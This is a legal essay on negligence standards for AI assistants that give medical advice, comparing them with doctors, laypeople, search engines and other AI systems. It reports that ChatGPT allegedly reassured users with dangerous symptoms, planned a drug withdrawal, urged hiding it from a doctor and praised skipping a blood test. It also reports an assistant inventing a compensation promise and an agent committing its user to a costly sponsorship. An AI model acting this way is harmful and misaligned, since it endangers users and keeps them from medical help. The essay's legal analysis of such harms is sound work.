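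Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) sets out the court's three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no recoverable damages. On fault, the most relevant issue here, the court asked what a reasonable publisher, with the skill and experience normal in its profession, would have done in OpenAI's position. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Walters offered no evidence of what that standard required or how OpenAI had fallen short of it. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce mistaken output, and Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Walters did not try to rebut him.

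Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes make things up. The court called this strict liability, because a developer that operated a language model would be liable for every mistake, "no matter the care it took". The court clearly rejected judging the company by its output alone, and a company that had taken exemplary care could cite the decision in its defense.

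But the ruling is weak authority for an injury case. It came from a trial court applying defamation law, the only recipient of the false statement did not believe it, and Walters admitted that it had done him no actual damage. Winters, by contrast, believed what he read. Goldman also sees a problem in measuring OpenAI against industry practice, because a company of its size more or less sets that practice and will probably always satisfy it, though smaller companies may not. A claimant could answer OpenAI's expert with *The T.J. Hooper*, since the best company in a lax industry can still be careless, but would need their own expert to describe better practice.

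### Graded duties in the Hangzhou decision

A Chinese court has described a provider's duties in more detail. The claimant had asked a general-purpose assistant about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus and repeated the error when he tried to correct it. It then generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information proved wrong, and suggested that he go to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed his claim in December 2025. Neither side appealed. The judgment was not public when two King & Wood Mallesons lawyers summarised it in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026).

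The court held that the promise did not bind the provider, because an AI system has no legal status of its own and nothing showed that the provider had used it to express an intention to pay. The remaining question was whether the provider had been at fault. The judges said that the duty of care had to vary with the technology and the setting, and they set different levels of care for different subjects.

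A provider has a relatively strict duty to review its assistant's output for illegal and harmful content, but no comparable duty to guarantee accuracy. Chinese regulations require effective measures to improve accuracy, which the court read as a duty about the provider's conduct. It thought that checking every answer to unpredictable questions in every field was not technically feasible.

The provider must also tell users prominently that the content is AI-generated and may be wrong. For professional questions that affect personal or property safety, it must add conspicuous warnings at appropriate times and places. It must normally use industry-standard technical measures that make the assistant at least as reliable as the market average. If the service extends to a field such as healthcare, psychological counselling or emotional companionship, the provider must meet higher technical requirements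 and give special protection.

The provider in this case had placed notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface. It had completed the required security filings, and it showed that it used several layers of safeguards. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes from the case that an error alone does not make a provider liable. She thinks several technical safeguards have helped providers defend claims, including retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers.

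Winters would have had a better case under these rules than the man in Hangzhou. When a user has just reported that he is too dizzy to stand, a general label saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes is hard to describe as a warning at the appropriate time. It is less certain whether the higher technical requirements would apply. A provider could argue that it offers a general service and that users bring up their health themselves. OpenAI could have argued this more easily in 2025, when Winters asked his questions, than after it launched a dedicated health product in 2026.

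The Hangzhou standard is lenient on ordinary subjects because an assistant of average reliability satisfies it. Under Learned Hand's reasoning, a court could find average reliability inadequate. The Hangzhou court emphasised that the claimant had suffered no actual harm, so nobody yet knows how it would apply the same duties if someone had died.

### Whether AI developers should have a professional standard

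The Georgia court borrowed the language of professional skill, and the Hangzhou court looked at the market average. Both came close to letting the industry define reasonable care. *AI Malpractice*, by Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, examines whether the law should let AI developers, as a profession, define their own standard of care, rather than whether an assistant's medical answers should match a doctor's.

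The customary care standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers does not let a jury find a whole profession too lax. The jury asks only whether the defendant departed from accepted practice. Where professionals belong to different schools of thought, following a minority school can be enough. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, argues that the customary standard suits an occupation that meets three conditions:

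- The work depends on judgement because the field is an inexact art.
- Serious harm will sometimes follow even from competent work.
- Society needs the service despite that harm.

Choi finds that AI development largely meets the condition about judgement. Much of the work is routine or follows established mathematics, but developers still use trial and error to choose a learning algorithm, its initial settings and the training data. AI development also meets the condition about unavoidable harm. In 2024, however, Choi did not think AI services had become essential to society, so he recommended strict liability for the time being. He would have courts later apply customary care where experts must use their discretion, and ordinary reasonable care where they can agree on common standards.

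That assessment is already dated. More than 40 million people a day now ask ChatGPT about healthcare, which strengthens OpenAI's argument that it provides an essential service, although heavy use does not prove that people have no good alternative. If a court accepted the argument, the effect on a claimant could be severe, because Choi's reasoning would move the company from strict liability towards a standard set by its own profession.

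Rebecca Crootof's review of the article for Jotwell uses OpenAI to show how much the choice of standard matters. Under ordinary reasonable care, a jury could find that the company did too little to reduce known risks, or that it should not have released ChatGPT so widely. Under a professional standard, OpenAI could credibly say that it does more than custom requires. Crootof also asks whether courts must apply one standard to everything a developer does. A mixed approach seems sensible for an AI assistant, because jurors are poorly placed to choose between learning algorithms but can understand an allegation that managers overruled the safety staff or that a warning was too vague.

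The most serious objection to judging conduct is that, under any of these standards, the exemplary company's user gets no compensation for his heart attack, although a doctor who had given him the same advice would have had to pay. The law review article *Just Strict Liability* goes further, arguing that people owe each other a kind of care that machines cannot give, because machines do not perceive and act as humans would. On this view, someone who hands that care over to a machine wrongs the person harmed, even if handing it over was reasonable, and should be strictly liable.

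Defenders of the negligence standard can reply that it has always left some injured people without compensation, including the woman hit by a cricket ball in *Bolton v Stone*. Someone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to support a scheme such as Logue's enterprise liability, but not to call a careful company negligent. A company can also be negligent after release. Once it learns that its assistant has told people with chest pain to stay at home, it will find it much harder to defend not fixing the fault. A duty to monitor would therefore protect later users, but not the first ones to receive the bad advice.

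### The reasonable computer and the reasonable algorithm

Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) makes the best-known case for judging what the machine did. Abbott was writing mainly about self-driving cars, and he assumed that suppliers of autonomous machines are probably strictly liable for injuries the machines cause. He worried that this would discourage companies from replacing human drivers with safer software, so he proposed that a supplier should be liable only for negligence if it proves that its machine is safer on average than a reasonable person.

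A court would ask whether the computer's act was negligent, and would disregard how well the company had designed or marketed the computer. The supplier would pay any damages, because a computer owns nothing. This test would apply to any task a person could reasonably have done, even if the computer had not replaced a particular human worker. Answering questions about symptoms would seem to qualify.

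Under this rule, the exemplary company would benefit if it could prove its assistant's safety, because it would not have to pay for an answer that was wrong but reasonable, such as one that failed to identify an embolism from a few vague symptoms. It would still have to pay the user whom its assistant told to stay at home with chest pain. Abbott thinks this is right because accident victims are entitled to careful conduct, however well designed the machine is.

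Abbott also argues against letting a manufacturer's good faith decide whether it gets the milder rule. Suppose Tesla predicts that its cars will cause one death every 200 million miles, and they actually cause one every 50 million. Under a good-faith rule, Tesla would still get the milder rule unless the claimant could show that Tesla knew or should have known the prediction was wrong, or that it had failed to monitor its cars. Abbott fears manufacturers would then have little reason to look hard for problems, so he prefers objective evidence of safety.

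His bargain is harder to apply to an assistant than to a car. It would relieve a company of strict liability, but American courts have not settled whether an assistant is a product subject to strict liability. If it is not, the company is already liable only for negligence, and judging its answers instead of its conduct would increase its liability.

Abbott's article leaves open what counts as careful conduct by a computer when computers and people are good at different things. Chagal-Feferkorn addresses that problem in *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?* (2021). She observes that several scholars had called for a "reasonable algorithm" standard, but nobody had worked out how a court would use one. She concludes that reasonableness is generally compatible with self-learning algorithms, provided the standard allows for the differences between human and algorithmic decisions.

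In Winters's case, ChatGPT could not examine his leg or listen to his chest, so it would be unfair to fault it for missing what a doctor would have found that way. But it does not get tired, and it had stored details from his earlier conversations. A court could reasonably expect an assistant with those abilities to connect groin tenderness with weeks of lying still in a recliner, even if a doctor seeing Winters for the first time in a busy clinic might not have asked about the recliner.

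Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, similarly argues for judging AI behaviour by the standard that American law applies to people. She reasons that because models imitate human behaviour, the way society governs that behaviour is a natural place to start.

Critics can object that this is in effect strict liability. If the exemplary company could not have prevented the dangerous answer at any reasonable cost, making it pay damages has nothing to do with fault. The Georgia court rejected Walters's argument for much the same reason. Choi adds that treating an AI system as a self-contained black box, whether as a kind of person or as a product, draws attention away from the people who built it.

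The test excuses wrong answers that a careful adviser could also have given. The law already holds careful employers liable for their employees' carelessness. A hospital that selects and trains its nurses well is still liable when one of them gives a patient the wrong dose. The comparison is imperfect because a nurse is a person whom a court can find at fault, and an AI assistant is not. American courts could extend the rule on employers to software, but they would be making new law. Abbott prefers legislation, partly because it would be faster.

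### Agents without intentions and the Reasonable Agent

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that many areas of law make liability depend on intent. AI agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do, so companies might escape liability by using them. Ayres and Balkin propose using objective standards instead. Negligence law has done so since the haystack case, *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), so a court could find advice careless without deciding what the model intended.

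This makes it possible to judge the answer, but Ayres and Balkin do not recommend doing so. They regard the programs as the means by which people and companies create risks, and they want rules and standards for design, training and implementation that make companies bear the cost of those risks. In copyright, for example, they would ask whether the company had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of infringement, and would protect it if it had, rather than litigate each output. If a court took the same approach to health advice, the exemplary company would win.

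Other scholars are more willing to attribute intentions to software. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) lists factors for deciding when the law should, for a particular purpose, treat AI conduct as intentional without making the system a legal person. Those factors could matter in a fraud case, but they matter much less for careless advice, because negligence does not require an intention to harm.

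A proposal from 2026 has a name that suggests a test of behaviour, but it is really about design. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests a "Reasonable Agent" standard for AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks over several steps. Yiheng Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what people do when they plan something together. They fit their plans to each other's, respond to each other and share an understanding of what they are doing. Users often treat an agent as a partner of this kind when it is not one, so the developer has to build in substitutes for what is missing. Yao sets four requirements:

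- Before any high-risk action, the agent must describe the action and get the user's confirmation. One of Yao's examples is an agent that was asked to arrange a speaking slot at Davos and committed its user to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.
- When a user might rely on a recommendation for an important decision, the interface must show how confident the system is, where the information came from and what is uncertain.
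- The agent must check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals, especially in long interactions and on sensitive subjects.
- The company that controls the records must keep tamper-evident logs of instructions, actions and approvals. If logs are missing, a court may draw an inference against it.

The confirmation requirement has little relevance to an assistant that only gives advice, because it is the user who acts. The other requirements fit Winters's complaint rather well. His lawyers say the reminders to see a doctor became less frequent as the conversations went on, and a periodic check on a sensitive subject could have brought them back.

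Yao prefers this test because judging whether an AI system's outputs are reasonable would require expertise in machine learning that most judges and juries lack, whereas a court can check whether a design feature exists. But when the output is advice, it seems easier to judge than the company's conduct. A doctor can tell a jury whether a careful adviser would have sent Winters to hospital, as doctors do in malpractice trials. Walters lost partly because he had no evidence about how a reasonable AI company works. Showing that a feature exists also proves little about whether it helps. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirmation requests and click through them, that displays of uncertainty may overload people, and that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions or the way people rely on AI.

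Even a court that judges only conduct will need to look at answers, because they are the best evidence of whether the precautions worked. A single transcript is poor evidence of this, since a careful company's AI and a reckless company's AI could both tell a man with chest pain to stay at home. The companies differ in how often this happens and what they did to prevent it. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would therefore make a pooled rate of harm part of the test itself. Winters's lawyers have shown what ChatGPT told one man over several months. To prove that OpenAI was careless, they will probably also need to show how ChatGPT answered other people with similar symptoms, and what the company knew about those answers.

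## Comparing the assistant with a licensed professional

Whether a court judges an assistant's answers directly or treats them as evidence about the company, it needs something to compare them with. Claimants' lawyers tend to choose a licensed professional. Matthew Bergman, who represents the mother of the student who died of an overdose, said in a Tech Justice Law Project press release that a licensed doctor who had done what ChatGPT did would face severe legal consequences. His remark relies on an argument with two premises:

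1. The law holds anyone who does a professional's work to that profession's standard.
2. An assistant does a professional's work when, for example, it interprets a user's test results or plans a user's treatment.

The law should therefore hold those answers to the professional standard, meaning the skill and knowledge that members of the profession normally have.

The second premise is true of only some answers. ChatGPT's list of possible causes for Winters's numb thigh resembled an entry in a medical encyclopedia, but interpreting his prostate results was a doctor's work. The first premise is less settled than it sounds, because courts have not always applied the professional standard to people who did skilled work without the usual qualifications.

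### A jeweller, a herbalist, a learner driver and a receptionist

In *Philips v William Whiteley* (1938), a jeweller pierced a woman's ears at a London department store. He had passed his needle through a flame and used disinfectant, but she developed an abscess in her neck and needed an operation. She argued that he should have taken a surgeon's precautions. The judge said that a customer who wants a surgeon's standard of care must go to a surgeon, and held that the jeweller only had to be as careful as a reasonably competent jeweller, which he had been.

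In *Shakoor v Situ* (2000), a herbalist practising traditional Chinese medicine in England prescribed a remedy for a skin condition. After nine doses, the patient fell ill and later died of liver failure, a very rare reaction. The judge did not hold the herbalist to a doctor's standard, because the herbalist had never claimed to be a doctor. But the judge also refused to assess his care only by the standards of traditional Chinese medicine. A herbalist who works alongside orthodox medicine has to find out whether medical journals have reported harm from his remedies. The herbalist won because the reports published by then would not have led a careful practitioner to stop prescribing the remedy.

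An AI provider would have to know what orthodox medicine has learned about the dangers of the treatments its assistant discusses, even if the provider said, like the herbalist, that it offers something different.

*Nettleship v Weston* (1971) is better for claimants. Mrs Weston, a learner driver, hit a lamp post and broke the kneecap of Mr Nettleship, who was teaching her. The Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, though he recovered only half his damages, as vLex's *Hinkson v Holder* recounts. Nettleship knew she was a beginner, but the case establishes that knowing about a risk does not by itself waive a claim. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)* extends the reasoning to junior and student health workers, who must have the minimum competence needed to keep patients safe.

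Australian law once made an exception for a passenger who had agreed to supervise a driver known to be unskilled, but the High Court abandoned it in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008).

The jeweller and learner driver cases seem to conflict, since both claimants knew that they were not dealing with an expert. One difference is that jewellers had an established way of piercing ears that was safe enough for most people, whereas no lesser standard of driving is safe enough for a public road. A provider will compare its assistant to the jeweller, because everybody knows that ChatGPT is a chatbot. The comparison is fair for low-risk questions, but nobody has established a safe enough way to plan withdrawal from a dangerous drug without a doctor.

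The UK Supreme Court's *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018) shows that a defendant needs little medical skill to be liable for misleading a patient. Michael Darnley went to a hospital emergency department after an attacker hit him on the head. He told the receptionist he felt he was about to collapse. She said he would have to wait up to four or five hours, when in fact a nurse would have assessed him within 30 minutes. He left after 19 minutes, collapsed at his mother's house and suffered permanent brain damage. The trial judge found that he would have made a nearly full recovery if he had collapsed at the hospital.

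Darnley lost at trial and on appeal, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for him. The duty of care was the hospital trust's, so it existed whether a doctor or a receptionist had misinformed him. Qualifications could still affect whether the duty was breached, because patients can expect only the skill appropriate to each person's task. The court therefore compared the receptionist with an averagely competent and well-informed emergency department receptionist. She did not have to give medical advice, but she had to avoid misleading patients about when they could get help.

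The court also rejected the argument that Darnley's decision to leave broke the chain of causation, because it was foreseeable that a patient who expected a five-hour wait might go home. OpenAI may argue that Winters chose to stay in his recliner. An English court could answer that he was quite likely to stay there after ChatGPT told him to wait for eight to ten more episodes.

These decisions support a narrower first premise. The law requires the skill appropriate to the task a defendant takes on, and the defendant's claimed role helps define that task. Under this premise, an assistant does not have to match a doctor's skill when it explains what a blood clot is. But when it tells a particular user that his symptoms are harmless, it has gone well beyond a receptionist's task, and the nearest comparison is a doctor.

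### How a provider's own claims can set the standard

American courts could reach a similar result through section 299A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It requires anyone who undertakes to provide services in a profession or trade to use the skill and knowledge that its members in good standing normally have in similar communities. The rule covers electricians and plumbers as well as doctors and lawyers. The standard changes for anyone who claims to have more or less skill than that. A doctor who claims to be a specialist must perform like one, and a person who makes clear that he lacks ordinary skill may be held to a lower standard.

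The exception gives OpenAI a plausible defence, because the company has long said that ChatGPT is not a doctor. When Chun asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether it was a medical device, for *Who's Liable for Bad Medical Advice in the Age of ChatGPT?*, it replied that it was not designed or certified to diagnose or treat anyone. But a representation of lesser skill can only help if it reaches the user in time. OpenAI's statement to Bloomberg Law that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care" came after the overdose suit, too late to warn the student.

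The assistant's behaviour can also contradict the company's modest description of it. A chatbot that gives a user a recovery plan implies that it can make one. If courts looked only at advertising, a provider could let its assistant act as a doctor and avoid a doctor's standard of care by never describing it as a doctor.

Some companies have claimed greater skill. DoNotPay, an American subscription service, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer and had not employed lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The company settled without admitting the allegations. The final order, issued in February 2025, required it to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and barred it from claiming without evidence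 that its service performs like a real lawyer.

The order enforces the law against deceptive advertising, so it does not establish how much care DoNotPay owed a customer who lost a case because of a badly drafted document. But DoNotPay itself advertised the comparison with a human lawyer, and the FTC asked for proof. A negligence claimant could use the same advertisements under section 299A to argue that the company had represented itself as having a lawyer's skill.

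General-purpose providers usually make vaguer claims. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. A claimant could quote him, but OpenAI would reply that a doctorate is not a medical licence and that nobody takes a launch speech as a promise about their own treatment. The remark would be even weaker evidence in a suit over the older GPT-4o.

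### How professions set their own standard

Comparing the assistant with a professional does not always favour the claimant, because the law gives professions considerable power to define their own standard. The leading English case is *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Doctors had given John Bolam electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors at the time disagreed about using relaxants. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

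Under *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, a judge cannot find negligence merely because they prefer one respectable body of professional opinion to another. Perera (2010), in *Has Bolitho affected assessment of the appropriate standard of medical care?*, recalls a judge accepting that eleven surgeons out of a possible thousand might be enough to form such a body.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, although it will rarely do so. A doctor had failed to attend a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, who then suffered a cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. The claim still failed because the doctor said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and the experts who supported that decision had defensible reasons.

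Under these rules, a provider could win if some responsible doctors would have given the same answer as its assistant, even if most doctors would have answered differently. It would need the support of doctors, though, because evidence that other AI companies' assistants give the same answer would not show that medical opinion accepts it.

The barrister Harry Lambert thinks *Bolam* may not help a provider whose chatbot misreads clear data. In Outer Temple Chambers' *The ChatBot will see you now*, he relies on *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), a misdiagnosis case in which the judge distinguished treatment decisions, where doctors weigh risks against benefits, from "pure diagnosis", where the answer is right or wrong. Lambert infers that a provider could not excuse a misread laboratory result by calling such errors an accepted quirk of language models.

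His argument would help a user whose assistant read a high test result as normal. It would help Winters less, because his groin tenderness involved no clear data to misread. The judge in *Muller* also thought precedent still required him to apply *Bolam* as qualified by *Bolitho*, so English law has not settled the point.

Lambert adds that a negligence court would give little or no weight to the software's benefits to society. That seems too strong, because the Compensation Act 2006 expressly lets English judges consider whether requiring a precaution would discourage a desirable activity.

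American courts generally ask what a "reasonable, similarly situated professional" would have done, as Chun puts it, and often rely on expert testimony and clinical guidelines. In May 2024 the American Law Institute approved a restatement on medical malpractice that moves away from the traditional reliance on custom. It defines reasonable care as what similar medical providers regard as competent in the same circumstances, and it allows a jury to find customary care inadequate.

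The restatement does not bind courts, but if states adopt it, doctors will lose some of the protection they now get from following customary practice, a protection the court denied to the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. An AI provider would then gain less from persuading a court to treat it like a physician.

### The plan for stopping an epilepsy drug

Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy. Lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug, had reduced her seizures to a few a month, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. She worried that the drug was affecting her speech. Amazon had told her in November 2025 that it would lay her off, and she wanted to speak more fluently in job interviews. Her US work permission would run out in mid-February.

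EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) summarises the parents' complaint, filed on 27 October 2026. They allege that GPT-4o gave their daughter a plan to cut her epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days, starting on 16 January. ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan at an appointment on 29 January, and praised her when she declined a blood test to measure the drug.

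As the dose fell, Wan described confusion, memory gaps and unusual episodes. According to the Free Press Journal, the New York Times reviewed her messages and found that she had raised concerns at least 158 times, while ChatGPT repeatedly reassured her. When she brought up a head pain on 11 February, the chatbot reportedly described it as "not dangerous".

She died around 12 February. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medicine. Her lamotrigine level after death was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, below the laboratory range of 3 to 14. No court has tested the claim that the plan contributed to her death. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said newer models are better at recognising when a situation needs urgent attention.

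The length of the plan may not be the best evidence against OpenAI. EconoTimes notes that the drug's American label calls for reducing the dose in steps over at least two weeks, generally by about half each week, and the 25-day plan was longer than that. ynet's *Don't Tell the Doctor* (2026) reports that the complaint nevertheless says the plan contradicted the approved instructions and that no doctor had prescribed it. The individual steps may have been too steep, but a neurologist, a pharmacist and a general practitioner would each have had reasons to intervene before working out any steps.

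A neurologist would first have asked whether Wan should stop the drug at all. Official guidance in England discusses withdrawal for people who have had no seizures for two years and advises reducing the dose gradually, usually over at least three months. Wan was still having seizures every month. A neurologist would probably have investigated whether the drug or the epilepsy was causing her speech problems, and might have tried a lower dose or introduced another drug first. Wan was entitled to refuse treatment. If she had insisted on stopping, a careful neurologist would have explained the risk of death, arranged monitoring, and made sure somebody could help her during a seizure.

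A pharmacist would probably not have designed the plan. A careful one would have asked the patient whether her prescriber knew she was lowering the dose, and offered to call them. The pharmacist would also have warned her that people who stop lamotrigine for more than several days usually have to build the dose up again slowly, because restarting at the full dose can cause a dangerous rash.

A general practitioner would probably have told Wan to keep taking the drug until she had spoken to her neurologist, and would have tried to bring that appointment forward. Once she reported confusion and memory gaps, a careful general practitioner would have suspected more seizures and sent her for urgent care.

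At trial, expert witnesses would have to confirm these sketches, and they might disagree about the speed of the reduction. OpenAI might find a neurologist who would defend a 25-day schedule. It could also argue that Wan had already decided to stop, and that a gradual plan was safer than stopping overnight. This is a serious defence of the schedule, but not of the advice to hide the plan or the repeated reassurance. It is hard to imagine a responsible body of neurologists, pharmacists or general practitioners defending either. Doctors told the New York Times that they had never heard of "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term ChatGPT had used, and would not recommend it.

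For the most serious allegations, it makes little difference which profession the assistant is compared with. Even the standard for a receptionist in *Darnley* might be enough, because a receptionist who discouraged a patient from telling the doctor something important would be keeping her from help.

### Objections to the professional comparison

Like a doctor who advises patients by telephone, an assistant cannot examine anyone. A telephone doctor who cannot rule out a blood clot sends the patient to someone who can. The lack of an examination changes what a careful adviser does, but a doctor is still a suitable comparison. Unlike the doctor, an assistant usually cannot book an appointment or call back the next day. A court should not blame the assistant for that, but the assistant can still urge the user to be examined in person.

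An assistant cannot order tests either, but it can ask for results and say which test would settle a question. This objection is weak in Wan's case because, according to the complaint, she had the chance to take a blood test and ChatGPT praised her for declining it.

The lack of a licence is a better objection. Doctors accept strict duties in return for powers that a provider does not have, such as prescribing. A licence also tells patients whom they can trust, and the woman in *Philips* knew that the jeweller was not a surgeon. A provider can fairly use this point when its assistant gives general information. It is much weaker when the assistant takes over a decision about treatment, because a person without a licence would then owe patients less care than a doctor for the same dangerous work. *Nettleship* makes that hard to accept, since the learner had not yet passed her driving test.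 (Whether breaking a statute against unlicensed practice is itself proof of negligence is a separate question.)

The fourth objection is that an assistant has no speciality. *Maynard* holds a specialist to the ordinary skill of a doctor in the appropriate speciality, and doctors choose their field and turn away patients they are not competent to treat. An assistant that had to match a specialist in every field would need more expertise than any human has.

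A general practitioner is a fairer comparison for a general-purpose assistant, because both take questions about anything. Part of a general practitioner's skill is knowing when to refer a patient. If a provider lets its assistant plan an epilepsy patient's withdrawal from a drug instead of referring the patient, the provider has taken on a neurologist's task and should meet a neurologist's standard. The provider can avoid that standard by training the assistant to refer such requests, which comes close to choosing a speciality. But providers may then refer too many requests, and users with no doctor would lose help that was usually good.

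The comparison with a doctor may also be too lenient, because an assistant can have more information than any doctor would. *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. The case note *Professional to use Skilled Persons Ordinary Care* explains that in English law, a professional who knows more than the ordinary practitioner, and should therefore foresee harm, cannot rely on the ordinary practitioner's ignorance. In California, Wan's parents could make a similar argument about her message history. The court would then have to decide whether OpenAI knew what was in those messages even if no employee had read them.

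## Comparing the assistant with laypeople, other sources and other AI systems

OpenAI is unlikely to accept a doctor as the standard for ChatGPT's answers, so its lawyers will need to propose another comparison. They could choose a well-informed layperson, because the company says ChatGPT is not a doctor. They could also choose whatever the user would otherwise have consulted, which for many people is a search engine or nothing, or the other AI systems available at the time. The layperson standard may be stricter than OpenAI would like, although all three sound more lenient than a doctor.

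### A well-informed layperson

People who ask a friend about their symptoms don't expect the friend to know what a neurologist knows. If ChatGPT is comparable to a well-read friend, OpenAI only has to show that a sensible person without medical training could have said the same thing.

Writers on self-driving cars have taken this kind of comparison furthest. Philip Koopman, of Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor in Miami, propose a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver". In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, they explain that a court could find the Computer Driver negligent whenever it drove with less care than an attentive and unimpaired human driver would in similar circumstances.

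Ordinary people set the norm for careful driving because most adults can drive. Most adults cannot interpret a prostate test or plan a withdrawal from lamotrigine, so doctors set the norm for both. If Bowen Wan had asked a sensible friend for a schedule to stop her epilepsy drug, the friend would have told her to ask her neurologist. People at Scott Winters's church thought he was crazy for staying in his recliner instead of going to hospital.

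A layperson's most useful medical skill is recognising when a question is too hard. An assistant held to a layperson's standard would therefore have to stop where a sensible layperson would. A provider that lets it go further, towards a doctor's range of tasks, can no longer use the comparison to excuse the assistant's mistakes.

Comparing the assistant with a friend is also too generous in one respect. A friend may not know that two common medicines are dangerous together, but an assistant trained on an enormous amount of medical text can usually identify the danger. The provider's marketing matters too, as Wong's article in Counsel suggests, because a company that advertises medical ability will struggle to argue that its product should be judged like a well-meaning neighbour.

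Even for driving, some writers want a stricter standard than the ordinary motorist. *Better Than Whom?*, an article in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, points out that people judge a bus driver who hits a student near a school much more severely than an average motorist, because they expect a professional to know and perform better. It would apply the professional standard to self-driving cars that carry paying passengers. A company that answers health questions for millions of people as a business looks more like the bus operator than like a friend giving advice.

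### A search engine, or nothing

Some users have no doctor, and others would wait weeks to see one. A provider can fairly argue that a court should compare its assistant with the help these users would otherwise have had. If they would have typed their symptoms into a search engine or sought no help, even an imperfect assistant may be an improvement.

This argument has some basis in section 323 of the *Restatement*, the rule on people who undertake a service for someone else's safety. In *Defensive AI*, David Gringras, a researcher at Harvard's school of public health, applies the rule to chatbots. He argues that AI companies had no obligation to answer health questions, but once they started, they had a duty not to leave users worse off. A provider could use this as a defence by showing that a user was no worse off than if the assistant had not answered.

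Sometimes, though, no answer is safer than a reassuring one. Gringras imagines a woman with persistent headaches, odd peripheral vision and unexplained weight loss. If she gets no answer, she stays worried and may see a doctor. She is less likely to go if a chatbot tells her that headaches are common and that screens strain the eyes, even though both statements are true. He compares this to *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros.* (1935), in which a woman fell ill in a New York department store. Staff moved her to the store's infirmary, where she died six hours later. The store had owed her no medical care, but by putting her in a private room it had prevented passers-by from seeing that she needed an ambulance.

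The comparison with a search engine has a similar weakness. Gringras distinguishes between returning ten links to health articles and writing a personal assessment addressed to "you". A list of links for groin tenderness and dizziness would have left Winters to draw his own conclusion, and some of the results might have frightened him into going to hospital. (Search engines now also put AI-written summaries above their links, so part of this comparison is really with another AI system.)

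A more basic difficulty is that the required care would vary with each user's alternatives. Suppose two people receive the same dangerous answer. One lives next to a clinic, and the other lives 200 miles from the nearest doctor and would have asked nobody. The answer would be careless towards the first and perhaps acceptable towards the second, so the provider would owe the least care to the people with the fewest alternatives. Negligence law does not normally vary the standard in this way. Unless a statute protects him, a doctor at a free clinic cannot excuse a careless diagnosis by saying that the patient would otherwise have had none. What the user would otherwise have done matters mainly for causation.

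A provider cannot defend itself by comparing totals, because under section 323 a court looks at the risk to the person who received the help. Suppose 50 users describe a genuine emergency, and 30 of them would have gone to hospital without any advice. The assistant persuades 15 of the other 20 to go, but reassures five of the 30 into staying at home. The number who go rises from 30 to 40, which is a good result, but the five are worse off than if they had never asked. They are the ones who will sue, and the benefit to the other 15 does not cancel their claims.

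When a court decides whether OpenAI should have blocked health questions altogether, it should count the 15 people the assistant prompted to go to hospital, because they would not have gone if their questions had been blocked. Those 15 are much less relevant to whether the assistant should have reassured the five people it did.

### Other AI systems of the same date

Comparing an assistant with competing assistants avoids expecting it to do things that no chatbot can do, such as feeling a patient's leg. It also gives the court observable evidence, because an expert could send Winters's messages to other assistants from July 2025, if any are still running, and count how many tell him to go to hospital.

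Once computers have proved safer than people, Abbott would replace the reasonable person with the "reasonable computer" as the standard for everybody. If a self-driving Audi hit a child, the court could consider how quickly a self-driving Volvo would have stopped. The same standard would apply to human drivers, who would have to pay for a crash that a computer could have avoided.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) objects to holding humans to a machine standard. On the roads, people who lost out would at least benefit from fewer deaths, but in fields such as exchange trading the standard might eliminate jobs without bringing any such benefit. A milder version of Abbott's idea is already part of the debate in England. The Law Gazette reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a lawyer could be liable for failing to use AI when a reasonably careful professional would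 have used it.

Abbott mentions the customary, average and safest technology as possible measures but does not choose between them, although the choice matters a great deal for assistants.

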